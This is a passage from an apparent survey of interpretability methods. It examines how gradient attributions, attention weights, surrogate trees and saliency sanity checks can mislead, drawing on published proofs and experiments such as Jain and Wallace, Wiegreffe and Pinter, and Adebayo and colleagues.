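Adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on differences between logits. But each logit's gradient changes by ∂g/∂x, which can take any value. In the three-word model, adding 5·x_3 to both logits leaves the probability of "favourable" at 0.62. The gradient of its logit changes from (−0.54, 1.09, −0.10) to (−0.54, 1.09, 4.90), so word 3 now looks most important.

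Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, carried this out on the image classifier VGG19. They summed the activations in the top-left corner of the last pooling layer, multiplied the total by ten and added the result to every logit. Grad-CAM then highlighted the top-left corner of the image, whether it was supposed to locate a football, a maze or a dog. The classifier's probabilities didn't change, and further training would not remove the addition because it has no effect on the classifier's error.

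Explaining a probability or the difference between two logits avoids this problem, since the added function cancels in both. With two classes, the two choices give the same ranking, because the gradient of the probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the difference.

Logit gradients can be arbitrary, yet they often highlight sensible parts of an image. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest this is because the logits of ordinary classifiers also roughly model what images in each class look like. Training a classifier to strengthen this model made its gradients more structured, and weakening the model made them less structured. A sensible-looking saliency map for a dog image may therefore reflect what a typical dog looks like as well as how the network distinguishes dogs from other things.

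#### Agreement on real data

Gradients can also differ between models that agree on every input that occurs in practice. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) considers data in which the second of two measurements is always a fixed multiple of the first, x₂ = δ·x₁. It compares these models:

f(x) = β·x₂, with gradient (0, β)

h(x) = β·x₂ + γ·(x₂ − δ·x₁), with gradient (−γδ, β + γ)

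The extra term in h is zero for all real data, so the models make the same predictions on that data. If δ = 2, β = 1 and γ = 5, their gradients are (0, 1) and (−10, 6). The paper treats this difference as a failure of gradient methods and argues that x₁ should receive zero for both models, because it adds no information about the prediction once we know x₂. But x₂ also adds no information once we know x₁, so this rule would give both inputs zero.

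The gradients correctly describe the two functions. If someone changed x₁ alone, h would respond and f would not. This difference matters if such inputs can arise, for example through a faulty sensor. A surrogate tree has the same ambiguity. A tree grown on real data alone would be identical for f and h, but TREPAN's independently drawn inputs could lead to different trees.

#### Shifting the input

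Multiplying a gradient by the input introduces another kind of dependence. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, compare two networks that read the same images in different encodings, such as pixel values from 0 to 1 and from −1 to 0. If the encoding adds a constant vector m to every image, a change to the first layer's constants cancels it:

b₂ = b₁ − w·m

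The two networks have the same weights, gradients and predictions, but gradient × input differs between them at each pixel j by the input shift m_j times the gradient. A black pixel gets an attribution of zero in the original encoding and the negative of its gradient in the shifted one. Kindermans and colleagues used a hand-drawn cat to design a shift to control what the attribution would show.

Integrated gradients gives the same result for both networks if the baseline shifts along with the images. An all-zero baseline doesn't shift, so the attributions change. A black image shifts correctly when m is the same at every pixel, but a rule that fills the baseline with the smallest pixel value in the dataset fails when m is a checkerboard. The formula is sound in these cases, and the attributions change because the rule for choosing the baseline gives a different reference image for each encoding.

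### The limits of complete and linear attributions

Integrated gradients and SHAP owe much of their appeal to properties that their developers proved. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, show that these same properties can make attributions useless for common questions. Their theorem covers any method that is both complete and linear:

- **Complete:** the attributions sum to f(x) minus the model's average output over the baseline. The baseline can be one input or a whole distribution of inputs.
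- **Linear:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's attribution is what the method would give for its own function alone.

The theorem concerns what a model does near an input x when one feature changes. Someone might want to know whether a higher income would raise an applicant's chance of a loan, or whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis. Suppose the person has to choose between two possible behaviours using only the attribution. Let the sensitivity and specificity be the chances of recognizing each behaviour correctly, in the worst case over all the models that have it. Then:

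specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip achieves equality, so no way of reading the attribution can guarantee better results than guessing.

A single feature is enough to show why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input be 1, and consider these models:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Near the input, the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | rises |
| 3x up to 0.5, then 2 − x | 0 | 1 | 1 | falls |
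| 3 − 5x up to 0.5, then x | 3 | 1 | −2 | rises |

With one feature, completeness means the attribution equals the difference between the two outputs. The models in the first two rows have the same attribution, but increasing the feature raises the output in one and lowers it in the other. The model in the last row behaves like x near the input, but its attribution is negative. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near x and any attribution value, some model has both. They use linearity to extend the argument from one feature to many.

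The theorem requires that the feature can vary continuously around x and that the baseline includes values outside the range of interest. It also requires that the set of possible models contains every function that has the chosen behaviour near x and consists of two linear pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this second condition, but linear models don't, and for them the attributions do identify the model's behaviour.

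Bilodeau and colleagues give a clinical example in which researchers assessing eligibility rules for cancer trials took SHAP-style values close to zero as a sign that a rule had no effect on the results. The example illustrates the risky inference well, but it doesn't quite fit the theorem, because a trial either has a rule or doesn't, so the feature isn't continuous. A value near zero could still mislead, since a rule might help in some combinations of rules and do harm in others.

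The theorem is also about the worst case, and attributions might work better on trained networks than on the models in the proof. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained small networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They tested whether attributions could predict how raising a feature would change the output, and whether they could predict if the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a linear model around the input, did much better on some of the tabular data. No method did well on the images, where each feature was a single pixel.

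The theorem doesn't apply to plain gradients because they aren't complete and don't involve a baseline. They reliably show whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change. The more sharply the model curves, the smaller that change must be. For example, 100x² has a slope of zero at x = 0 but has risen by 1 at x = 0.1.

The proposed remedy is to state the question precisely and then query the model. Suppose the output can't change faster than L per unit of the feature, and we want to detect a change of at least ε somewhere in a range of width δ. If the output does change that much, it must differ from its original value over a stretch of about 2ε/L. Each random query finds that stretch with a probability of about 2ε/(Lδ), so after n queries:

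sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

For L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, each query has a 40% chance of success, and five queries raise that to 92%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% takes about 20,000 queries. That is practical for many models, and the method requires only query access. But these queries can settle only one question about the model's behaviour, and the person has to know in advance what to ask.

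### Backward rules that lose the later layers

Altered backward rules can produce different results for networks that compute the same function. But some of these rules fail to distinguish very different networks or classes because of how signals combine on the way back to the input.

Guided backpropagation passes only positive signals. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, conclude that it partly reconstructs the input image and that this reconstruction is unrelated to the network's decision. A filter is active when it resembles the patch of image in front of it, so the sum of the active filters also resembles the patch. Guided backpropagation adds up active filters using only positive multipliers, so the result can look like the image even when the filters are random. In an ordinary gradient, the multipliers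 have mixed signs and much of the resemblance cancels out.

*When Explanations Lie* (2019) gives a more general proof for rules that turn the backward pass into a chain of matrices without negative entries:

r_input = M₁·M₂·…·M_L·r_output

Apart from special cases, such as matrices with a column of zeros, a long chain of this kind approaches a matrix of rank 1, in which every column is a multiple of the same vector. The starting signal can then change the map's brightness but not its pattern.

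Suppose each layer has two units and the matrix [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. A signal that starts as (1, 0) becomes (2, 1), then (5, 4), and after six layers (365, 364). One that starts as (0, 1) becomes (364, 365). If the two signals represent a cat and a dog, their maps are almost identical. Changing the later layers would also make little difference, because the earlier ones push almost any signal towards the same pattern. Matrices with negative entries don't have to behave this way. A rotation, for example, keeps two signals as far apart as they started.

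The proof covers versions of layer-wise relevance propagation that pass back only positive contributions, but not the basic rule, which also passes back negative ones. Maps from the versions it covers may give some information about the early layers, but they are poor evidence of why the network preferred one class to another.

### How large an exact tree must be

A decision tree with enough leaves can match any function of yes-or-no features, but it may need an enormous number of them. The standard example is parity, which is true when an odd number of the n features are present. If a path through the tree skips a feature, changing that feature reverses the correct answer without changing the leaf. Every path must therefore test all n features, so the tree needs 2ⁿ leaves, or 1,048,576 for 20 features.

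If a surrogate tree for the parity of 20 binary features leaves out at least one feature on every path, exactly half of the inputs at each leaf have an odd number of ones. The tree's fidelity is therefore 50% when all inputs are equally common. Even a tree with 19 levels and half a million leaves would do no better than random guessing. Yet a network with about 20 ReLU units can compute this function, and a person can state it in one sentence.

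The result depends on which splits the tree may use. With TREPAN's m-of-n splits, a tree could test whether at least one feature is present, then at least two, and so on. This would give the exact count with only 21 leaves, although a greedy algorithm might not find these splits.

For continuous features, the difficulty is often a diagonal boundary. Suppose a bank approves a loan whenever income exceeds debt, with both scaled to run from 0 to 1. An ordinary tree compares one feature at a time with a fixed number, so it can only approximate the diagonal with a staircase. If it divides the range of incomes into k equal columns and splits once on debt in each, it has 2k leaves and misclassifies 1/(4k) of the unit square. Matching 99% of evenly spread applicants takes 50 leaves, and 99.9% takes 500, but none of those leaves contains the bank's rule. The soft trees of Frosst and Hinton can compare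 income with debt in a single split.

A collection of trees can be much more compact than a single tree. The trees can be combined into one by attaching a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, then a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on. *On Computing Optimal Tree Ensembles* (2023) calculates that combining ℓ trees with s questions each produces a tree with at most (s + 1)^ℓ − 1 questions. For ten trees with three questions each, the limit is 1,048,575. The paper also proves that some datasets require an exponentially larger single tree.

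#### Checking for an exact match

Even checking that a given small tree matches a collection of trees on every input can be hard. Vidal and colleagues prove this by translating a logic problem, 3-SAT, into a vote among trees. A 3-SAT formula has k clauses, each true if at least one of three conditions holds, and the task is to decide whether all k can be true at once. Each clause becomes a small tree that votes "true" when the clause holds. Another k − 1 trees always vote "false". "True" needs k of the 2k − 1 votes to win, so it wins only if every clause holds.

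The simplest surrogate is a single leaf that always answers "false". It matches the vote on every input if and only if no input satisfies the formula. Any method that could check the match quickly in all cases would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly. Checking the match is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless P = NP.

A problem that is hard in the worst case can still be easy in other cases. Vidal and Ferry (2026) note in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that solvers for a common class of such problems have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s. Vidal and colleagues found provably smallest trees for six real datasets, but the results were not always readable. The original collections of trees had an average of 51 leaves in total, while the exact trees of minimum depth had an average of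 567 and as many as 4,091.

A weaker guarantee takes much less computation and works for any model. If a tree matches the model on 3,000 inputs drawn at random, we can be 95% confident that it disagrees on fewer than 0.1% of inputs from the same source, since a higher rate would almost always have produced at least one mismatch. The guarantee doesn't extend to inputs from a different source, and it doesn't rule out a mismatch on the particular input a person wants explained.

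## Experiments that change attention weights

Proofs show that many sets of attention weights can give the same output, but not how much this matters in trained models. To find out, researchers have shuffled, replaced or erased the weights and measured how the predictions changed. The first results, in 2019, started a dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Those experiments used small recurrent networks, and more recent ones use language models.

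### Do the weights agree with other measures?

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained recurrent networks with additive attention on tasks such as judging film reviews and finding diagnoses in hospital records. They reasoned that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

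They ranked the words in each text by attention weight and compared this ranking with rankings by the size of gradient × input and by the change in the prediction when a word was left out. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The table shows average correlations with the attention ranking, given as a range where the two classes differ.

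| Task | Gradients, recurrent network | Leave-one-out, recurrent network | Gradients, averaging network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| World or business news (AG News) | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |

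A correlation of 0.37 means the two rankings put about two-thirds of word pairs in the same order, compared with the half expected by chance.

The last column is for a simpler network that processes each word separately before taking the weighted average. Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent network's correlations were so much lower because its hidden states mix information from the whole text.

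Texts also contain many irrelevant words, which are ranked more or less at random, and this could lower τ. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this, but pointed out that it should also lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out. Those two measures agreed with each other much better than either did with attention, except on one task that involved comparing two sentences. Attention may still rank the same few words at the top and differ only further down.

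When computing gradients, Jain and Wallace made the debatable choice to cut the backward pass at the attention layer, which holds the attention weights fixed. They wanted to know how the output responds to a word if its attention weight stays at the value shown in the heat map. In the three-word model, this choice reverses the sign of the correlation. With attention fixed, the gradients have sizes 0, 0.6 and 0.1, and their τ with the attention weights (0.6, 0.3 and 0.1) is −0.33. The full gradients have sizes 0.54, 1.09 and 0.10, which gives a τ of +0.33. But the cut can't be the main reason for the weak correlations in the recurrent networks, because leave-one-out lets the attention weights adjust and produced similarly weak correlations there.

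Low agreement also doesn't show which measure is wrong. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes a later objection by Neely and colleagues, who found little correlation among a range of attribution methods. They argued that using agreement as a test assumes one of the methods is nearly ideal. Jain and Wallace had themselves warned against treating gradients as the ground truth.

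### Shuffled and adversarial weights

In the second test, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states the same, shuffled the attention weights of each text 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. The change was small for many texts, even where one word had a very large weight. For example, the model gave one negative film review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and shuffling the weights typically changed this by only 0.006.

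They then searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals without changing the predicted probability by more than 0.01. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 for identical weights to 0.69 for weights on entirely different words. For many texts, they found adversarial weights with a divergence close to 0.69. In the film review, the original weights emphasized "waste", while the adversarial ones emphasized "was".

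Shuffling matters much more in the three-word model, where it can move the output anywhere from −0.4 to 1.1 because the words have very different values. A recurrent network, by contrast, can store much the same summary of the text in many hidden states, and then almost any weighted average of them gives the same answer.

The diabetes task was the clearest exception. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the prediction considerably, and adversarial weights were hard to find. Jain and Wallace suggested that a few words in these records indicate the diagnosis so reliably that the prediction depends on giving them enough weight.

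"Attention is not Explanation" concludes that a heat map of attention weights can't show that the model made its prediction because it attended to particular words. But the paper concedes that the attention layer might be very unlikely to produce the adversarial weights, and that a text may contain several good reasons for the same label.

### Erasing the largest weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) independently ran a test that should be easier for attention to pass. They asked only whether a weight shows the importance of the vector it multiplies, whatever words that vector draws on. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the model's decision changed. The models sorted questions by topic or predicted a review's rating, choosing among five or ten possible answers.

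Serrano and Smith tested one set of models in which the final attention layer averaged sentence vectors. They compared erasing the largest attention weight with erasing another chosen at random. In 84% to 90% of cases, neither changed the decision. In 8% to 12%, only erasing the largest weight changed it, and in 1% to 3%, only erasing the random one did. Erasing the largest weight is therefore more likely to change the decision, but the model usually reaches the same decision without the sentence it weights most. One likely reason is that documents contain repetition. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it.

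To allow for such repetition, Serrano and Smith erased weights in order of ranked importance until the decision changed. With a good ranking, this should take few erasures. They compared ranking by the attention weights themselves with ranking by the gradient of the model's decision with respect to each weight.

The three-word model shows how these orders can differ. Suppose the decision is whether the output is above 0. Word 1 ranks first by attention, but erasing its weight raises the output from 0.5 to 1.25, so a second erasure is needed to change the decision. The gradient with respect to each weight is the word's value (0, 2 or −1), so word 2 ranks first by gradient. Erasing its weight lowers the output to −0.14, which changes the decision with one erasure.

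The results in trained models were similar. Sixteen of the models mixed information between neighbouring words or across the whole text before the attention layer. In ten of these, the gradient order needed fewer erasures than the attention order for more than half of the texts. In all sixteen, the gradient order needed fewer erasures at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more.

Some recurrent models kept their decisions until nearly all the attention weights had been removed. Models that mixed only neighbouring words changed their decisions sooner, and models with no mixing changed theirs soonest. In this last group, attention did about as well as gradients or better, which fits the high correlations that Jain and Wallace found for their averaging network.

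This test gives gradients an advantage, because they are calculated for the decision that the erasures are meant to change. Attention weights aren't specific to any answer. Serrano and Smith accepted that a large weight might mark a vector that pushes strongly towards another answer. Such a vector would not register as important in their test.

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but disputed what the shuffled and adversarial weights show. Jain and Wallace had rejected the premise that a word with a large weight is responsible for the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter rejected two premises of the argument against attention:

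- **An explanation must be the only one possible.** They hold that attention can provide an explanation without providing the sole explanation. A film review of average length has 179 tokens, and a binary classifier reduces them to one number, so it is unsurprising that many weightings lead to the same result.
- **Weights inserted by hand are real alternatives.** A trained model computes its weights with parameters that developed alongside the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace replaced the weights separately for each text, without finding parameters that would produce the replacements.

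Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four experiments of their own. The first checked whether the models needed attention at all, by training versions that gave every hidden state the same weight. On AG News, the F1 score was 0.960 with equal weights and 0.964 with learned ones. On 20 Newsgroups, the scores were 0.934 and 0.942. The gap was larger on the diabetes task, where the scores were 0.706 and 0.775. They argued that a task is of little use for testing attention as an explanation if the model doesn't need attention to do it, and they dropped both news datasets.

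This is a reasonable objection to some of the original evidence, especially since 20 Newsgroups had the lowest correlations in the table. But the problem remains, because learned attention did help with film reviews and diabetes, and its correlation with gradients was still below 0.5 on both.

The second experiment trained the same model from eight random starting points to measure how much attention weights vary from the starting point alone. The weights stayed much the same on SST, a dataset of short film-review sentences. They varied a great deal for patients without diabetes, so very different adversarial weights are less remarkable there. This variation also means that the heat map from one training run may not be a general account of the task.

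#### Testing the weights in a simpler model

In the third experiment, Wiegreffe and Pinter transferred attention weights to a simple network that processes each word without seeing its neighbours. They fixed the weights for each text and trained the rest of the network. If the weights mark informative words, they should improve the network's predictions. In the fourth experiment, they produced the adversarial weights for this test by training a complete second model to match the original's predictions while keeping its attention weights as different as possible from the original's. The adversarial weights therefore came from one set of parameters that worked for the whole dataset.

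| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The recurrent model's weights helped the simple network even more than its own learned weights did. The adversarial weights did much worse on three of the four tasks. This is good evidence that trained attention tends to give more weight to words that are informative on their own.

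For anaemia, however, the adversarial weights did as well as the originals. Wiegreffe and Pinter attributed this to the large share of positive cases and to a few telltale words that the adversarial model could not easily avoid. The adversarial weights were also closer to the originals than in the other tasks, with an average divergence of 0.58 rather than more than 0.61, but that difference is small and can explain only part of the result.

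The test doesn't establish that the recurrent model based its predictions on the words it weighted most, because a word can be informative by itself without the model having used it. On IMDB, the adversarial model's attention weights had an average divergence of 0.615 from the originals, close to the maximum, yet it scored 0.905, about the same as the original model's 0.902. The simple network scored only 0.700 with the same adversarial weights. The adversarial model could predict a review's sentiment from hidden states at uninformative words because those states contained information from elsewhere in the text.

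The trained adversaries therefore support part of the original case by showing that a model can produce such weights, at least for some tasks. But Wiegreffe and Pinter found that, for the same change in predictions, a trained model's weights could not differ as much from the original weights as those chosen separately for each text. They concluded that the results should worry anyone who wants a single faithful account of a prediction, but do not rule out attention as a plausible explanation.

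#### Later work on recurrent networks

Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, compared attention weights with mutual information, which measures how much a hidden state reveals about the model's output. In recurrent networks with additive attention, hidden states with larger weights tended to have higher mutual information, even after adversarial training. This relationship did not hold when the weights were close together, so small differences between words in a heat map may mean nothing.

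The result was weaker for scaled dot-product attention, the kind that transformers use. It also describes averages over a dataset, because Wen and colleagues grouped hidden states by the rank of their attention weights before measuring the information in each group. A hidden state can also contain information about the output without the model relying on that state, especially if other hidden states contain the same information.

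The type of task may matter too. Chaszczewicz cites an argument by Vashishth and colleagues that the 2019 studies concentrated on one type of language task and that attention is more explanatory in others. But Jain and Wallace also included question answering, and Wiegreffe and Pinter noted that shuffling the weights had a considerable effect when the questions were about CNN news articles.

### Attention and deletion in language models

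In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of pooling attention weights in language models: the mean over all heads and layers, the maximum, and attention rollout. They studied eleven models but could read attention weights from only five. These were four Qwen 2.5 models and one Llama 3.1 model, with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters.

The main task was to answer true-or-false questions about a passage. For each sentence in the prompt, the researchers recorded the attention it received from the position that predicts the answer. They then deleted the sentence and measured how the difference between the logits for "true" and "false" changed. The 3,270 prompts yielded 27,516 deletions per model.

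The open models distributed their attention in very similar ways. For mean attention, the median r² between two models was 0.90, meaning one model's scores accounted for 90% of the variation in the other's. Even the smallest Qwen model, which often gave different answers from the others, had similar attention scores. The effects of deletion were much less similar across the open models, with a median r² of 0.40. One model's attention predicted almost none of the variation in another's deletion effects, with a median r² of 0.005 or lower for all three ways of combining the weights.

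A model's attention could still predict the effects of deletion in that same model, but the similarity between models' attention scores limits how well. Suppose r² is 0.904 between the attention scores of models A and B, and 0.005 between B's attention scores and the effects of deletion in A. Then r² between A's attention scores and its own deletion effects can be at most about 0.14.

Another reason the figures are so low is that they take the direction of each effect into account. Deleting a sentence can push the answer towards either "true" or "false", but an attention weight can't be negative. When Chlenski and colleagues ignored direction and predicted only the size of the effect, mean attention accounted for about 20% of the variation.

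Part of that 20% comes from the question, which receives the most attention and has the largest effect when deleted. For sentences in the passage, mean and maximum attention accounted for 12% to 14% of the variation in the size of the deletion effect, or 9% to 11% after correcting for sentence length. Rollout accounted for 2%. By comparison, the distance that a deletion moved one model's final vector accounted for about 43% of the variation in another model's effects. Pooled attention therefore gives a little information about how much a sentence matters and almost none about which answer it supports.

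Rollout also had almost no correlation with the other two attention scores in the same models (r² ≤ 0.054). An explanation based on a language model's attention is therefore incomplete without a description of how the weights were combined.

### Directing attention to chosen words

Deleting a sentence changes the input, so it doesn't isolate the role of the attention weights. Dangal and Shakya changed the weights directly in four language models to test whether function words, such as prepositions and articles, help a model use earlier text because they receive attention. They added a constant δ to the attention score of every function word and punctuation mark before softmax, in all heads and layers.

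With the largest constant, δ = 2, the average attention on these tokens rose by 16% to 24%, but the predictions didn't consistently improve. GPT-2 and the smaller Llama model didn't improve significantly. OPT-1.3B improved by an average of 1.6 percentage points over distances of 10 to 30 tokens but got slightly worse over longer ones, so its net change was about zero. The larger Llama model got worse by up to 5 points.

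The largest of these models has only 3.2 billion parameters, and each Llama result comes from two random seeds. Dangal and Shakya checked the rise in attention only at a distance of 5 tokens, so attention may not have risen at the longer distances where they found no benefit. They also changed every head in the same way, so any benefit in a few heads could have been offset by harm in others.

They found that inserting a comma at a likely clause boundary harmed GPT-2's predictions much less than inserting a random content word. At 80 tokens, the probability of the correct word fell by 0.007 with commas and by 0.029 with random words. They suggest that function words help through the information in their vectors rather than through the amount of attention they receive. That would explain the two results, but the random words also went into random positions, so the comparison doesn't separate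 the effect of the comma from that of its position.

A further experiment tested whether models whose attention falls faster with distance are worse at retrieving facts. Each model had to pick the right name from four, so guessing would score 25%. At 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B scored 84% and the smaller Llama model 58.5%. This is what one would expect from the attention weights, because OPT's attention falls more slowly, although Dangal and Shakya present it as the opposite. Stronger evidence against attention is that both models did better at longer distances, where average attention was lower. However, the facts were also further apart in those tests, which may have made them easier to distinguish.

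### Heads that predict behaviour

Pooling attention across heads can hide individual heads that matter, so AT2 learns how much to rely on each one. Retrieval heads, which find relevant information in a long text, are an example of such heads.

*Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) tests these heads by having a model find one short sentence, the "needle", in a long text. Switching off randomly chosen heads of other kinds did not change the model's performance. The retrieval heads stayed the same when developers trained a base model further to handle longer texts or hold conversations. The paper argues that some memory-saving methods make models less factual because they remove what these heads use.

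*DeCoRe* (2024) applies the idea to summaries written by an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The summaries' factual consistency fell sharply as more retrieval heads were switched off, with a correlation of −0.93 between the number switched off and the consistency score. Switching off random heads gave a correlation of −0.94, but the decline was more gradual and varied more between runs. This difference is the better evidence that retrieval heads are special. The correlations alone don't show it, because they don't measure how steep a decline is.

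Switching off a head removes everything it adds to the model, including the values it carries. These experiments can therefore identify heads that a task depends on, but they don't show that a head's largest weight falls on the most important word. Testing that would require changing the weights within the head while keeping its values fixed, as Jain and Wallace did in their much smaller networks.

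## Randomization and planted-feature tests of gradient attributions

Researchers have tested gradient attributions by randomizing the model, by removing the highlighted pixels and training a new model on what is left, and by building models for which they already know which part of the input matters. They can test attention weights by changing them and seeing whether the prediction changes, because the weights are part of the model's computation. This test doesn't work for gradients, which come from a separate backward pass that has no effect on the prediction.

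### Randomizing the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) argued in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a map that explains what a network has learned should, at a minimum, change when random numbers replace the learned parameters. A method that fails this check cannot help find faults in a model, because its maps look much the same whatever the model has learned.

They randomized trained image classifiers one block of layers at a time, working down from the layer that produces the logits until no learned weights remained. For Inception v3, a large network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, this took 17 steps. They also randomized single layers and left the others intact. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorized more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its maps should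 differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

They measured the similarity between the old and new maps in four ways:

- the rank correlation between the attributions, with their signs
- the rank correlation between the sizes of the attributions, ignoring signs
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch and is 1 if they are identical
- the correlation between summaries of the edges in each map and their directions

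Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation hardly changed at any stage of the parameter test, which fits the proofs that it partly reconstructs the input. Its maps changed visibly in the label test but still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit. Adebayo and colleagues found such maps strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that uses no model.

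For integrated gradients and gradient × input, the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the other three measures stayed high, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks had been randomized. Both methods multiply by the input, which stays the same when the parameters change.

For example, suppose a row of four pixels has values 0, 0, 1 and 1. The trained network's gradient is (0.5, −0.2, 0.3, −0.4), and the randomized network's is (−0.1, 0.6, −0.5, 0.2). Multiplying each by the input gives (0, 0, 0.3, −0.4) and (0, 0, −0.5, 0.2). Both maps highlight the last two pixels. The rank correlation between the maps is 0.78 using absolute values and −1 using signed values, so the result of the randomization test depends on which are compared.

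### Disputes over the measure

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, tested this account by removing the multiplier from integrated gradients. On images, this roughly halved the SSIM between the original and randomized maps. On BERT, fine-tuned to classify film-review sentences, the original and randomized maps were dissimilar even with the multiplier, with a median cosine similarity close to zero. They suggest that a token's vector has no visible structure to carry over, and that summing its entries into one score per token cancels much of the multiplier's effect.

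Kokhlikyan and colleagues conclude that attributions are more sensitive to randomization for text than for images. However, their main comparison used SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. When they used signed rank correlation for both, it was close to zero each time, so the apparent difference may come largely from the choice of measure. Their samples were also small, with ten examples for the averaged results.

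Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a more basic problem with SSIM. For each patch, the index contains this factor:

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and C is 0.01, identical maps give 1 and unrelated maps give 0.005. A method that returned fresh random noise for every model would therefore get an almost perfect result, although its maps would contain no information about any model.

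Plain gradients look much like noise in deep ReLU networks, and some of their success in the randomization test may come from that noise. Binder and colleagues ranked the same methods by how far the prediction fell as they blurred the highest-scoring patches. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation beat plain gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients.

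They also argue that an accurate map shouldn't change completely when the top layers are randomized, because some parts of the image still have no effect on the lower layers and so can't affect the output. Units that were very active before randomization also tend to remain influential. Suppose one group of units is ten times as active as another group of the same size and contributes positively to a randomized unit above them. By their theorem, the less active group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more.

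Some networks also have connections that skip the randomized layer. In ResNet-34, randomizing one late layer left the logits strongly correlated with the originals. A faithful map should then stay similar, but the test would penalize that similarity. Binder and colleagues therefore recommend using randomization only to check whether a map responds to the parameters at all. A larger change in the map doesn't make one method better than another.

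### Disputes over the task and the network

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, questioned the images used in randomization tests. In the standard dataset of handwritten digits, the digit is the only thing in the picture. A trained network should respond to it, and a random network may too, so similar maps from the two networks don't show that the method ignores the model.

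One set of planted-feature tests used tasks in which a trained network has to rely on different parts of the image than a random one would. In one task, each picture contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to recognize the added shape, both with 99% accuracy. In another task, each image showed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. A network learned this task with about 77% accuracy. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, and the maps differed clearly from those of a random network.

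This result shows that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. It is weaker support for using the method, because Yona and Greenfeld judged example maps by eye and reported no similarity scores. They also compared maps from different networks, and guided backpropagation could pass that test while still producing nearly the same map for two classes in one network, as it did for the cat and the dog in the Grad-CAM paper. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the randomization test may be too easy to pass to help in choosing between methods.

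Test results also depend on the network's design. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) randomized the parameters of three networks that find and label objects in photographs. They scored how visibly the maps changed, with higher scores meaning more sensitivity to the parameters. Guided backpropagation and integrated gradients both scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0, but scored 1 and 5, respectively, on Faster R-CNN.

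Guided backpropagation did well on EfficientDet-D0 because this network has no ReLU units. The method changes only the backward rule for ReLU, so here it returned the plain gradient. On Faster R-CNN, the randomized maps contained a checkerboard pattern that raised their SSIM even when they highlighted different places. These scores come from only 15 images and the researchers' own visual judgement, but both explanations can be checked against how guided backpropagation and SSIM work.

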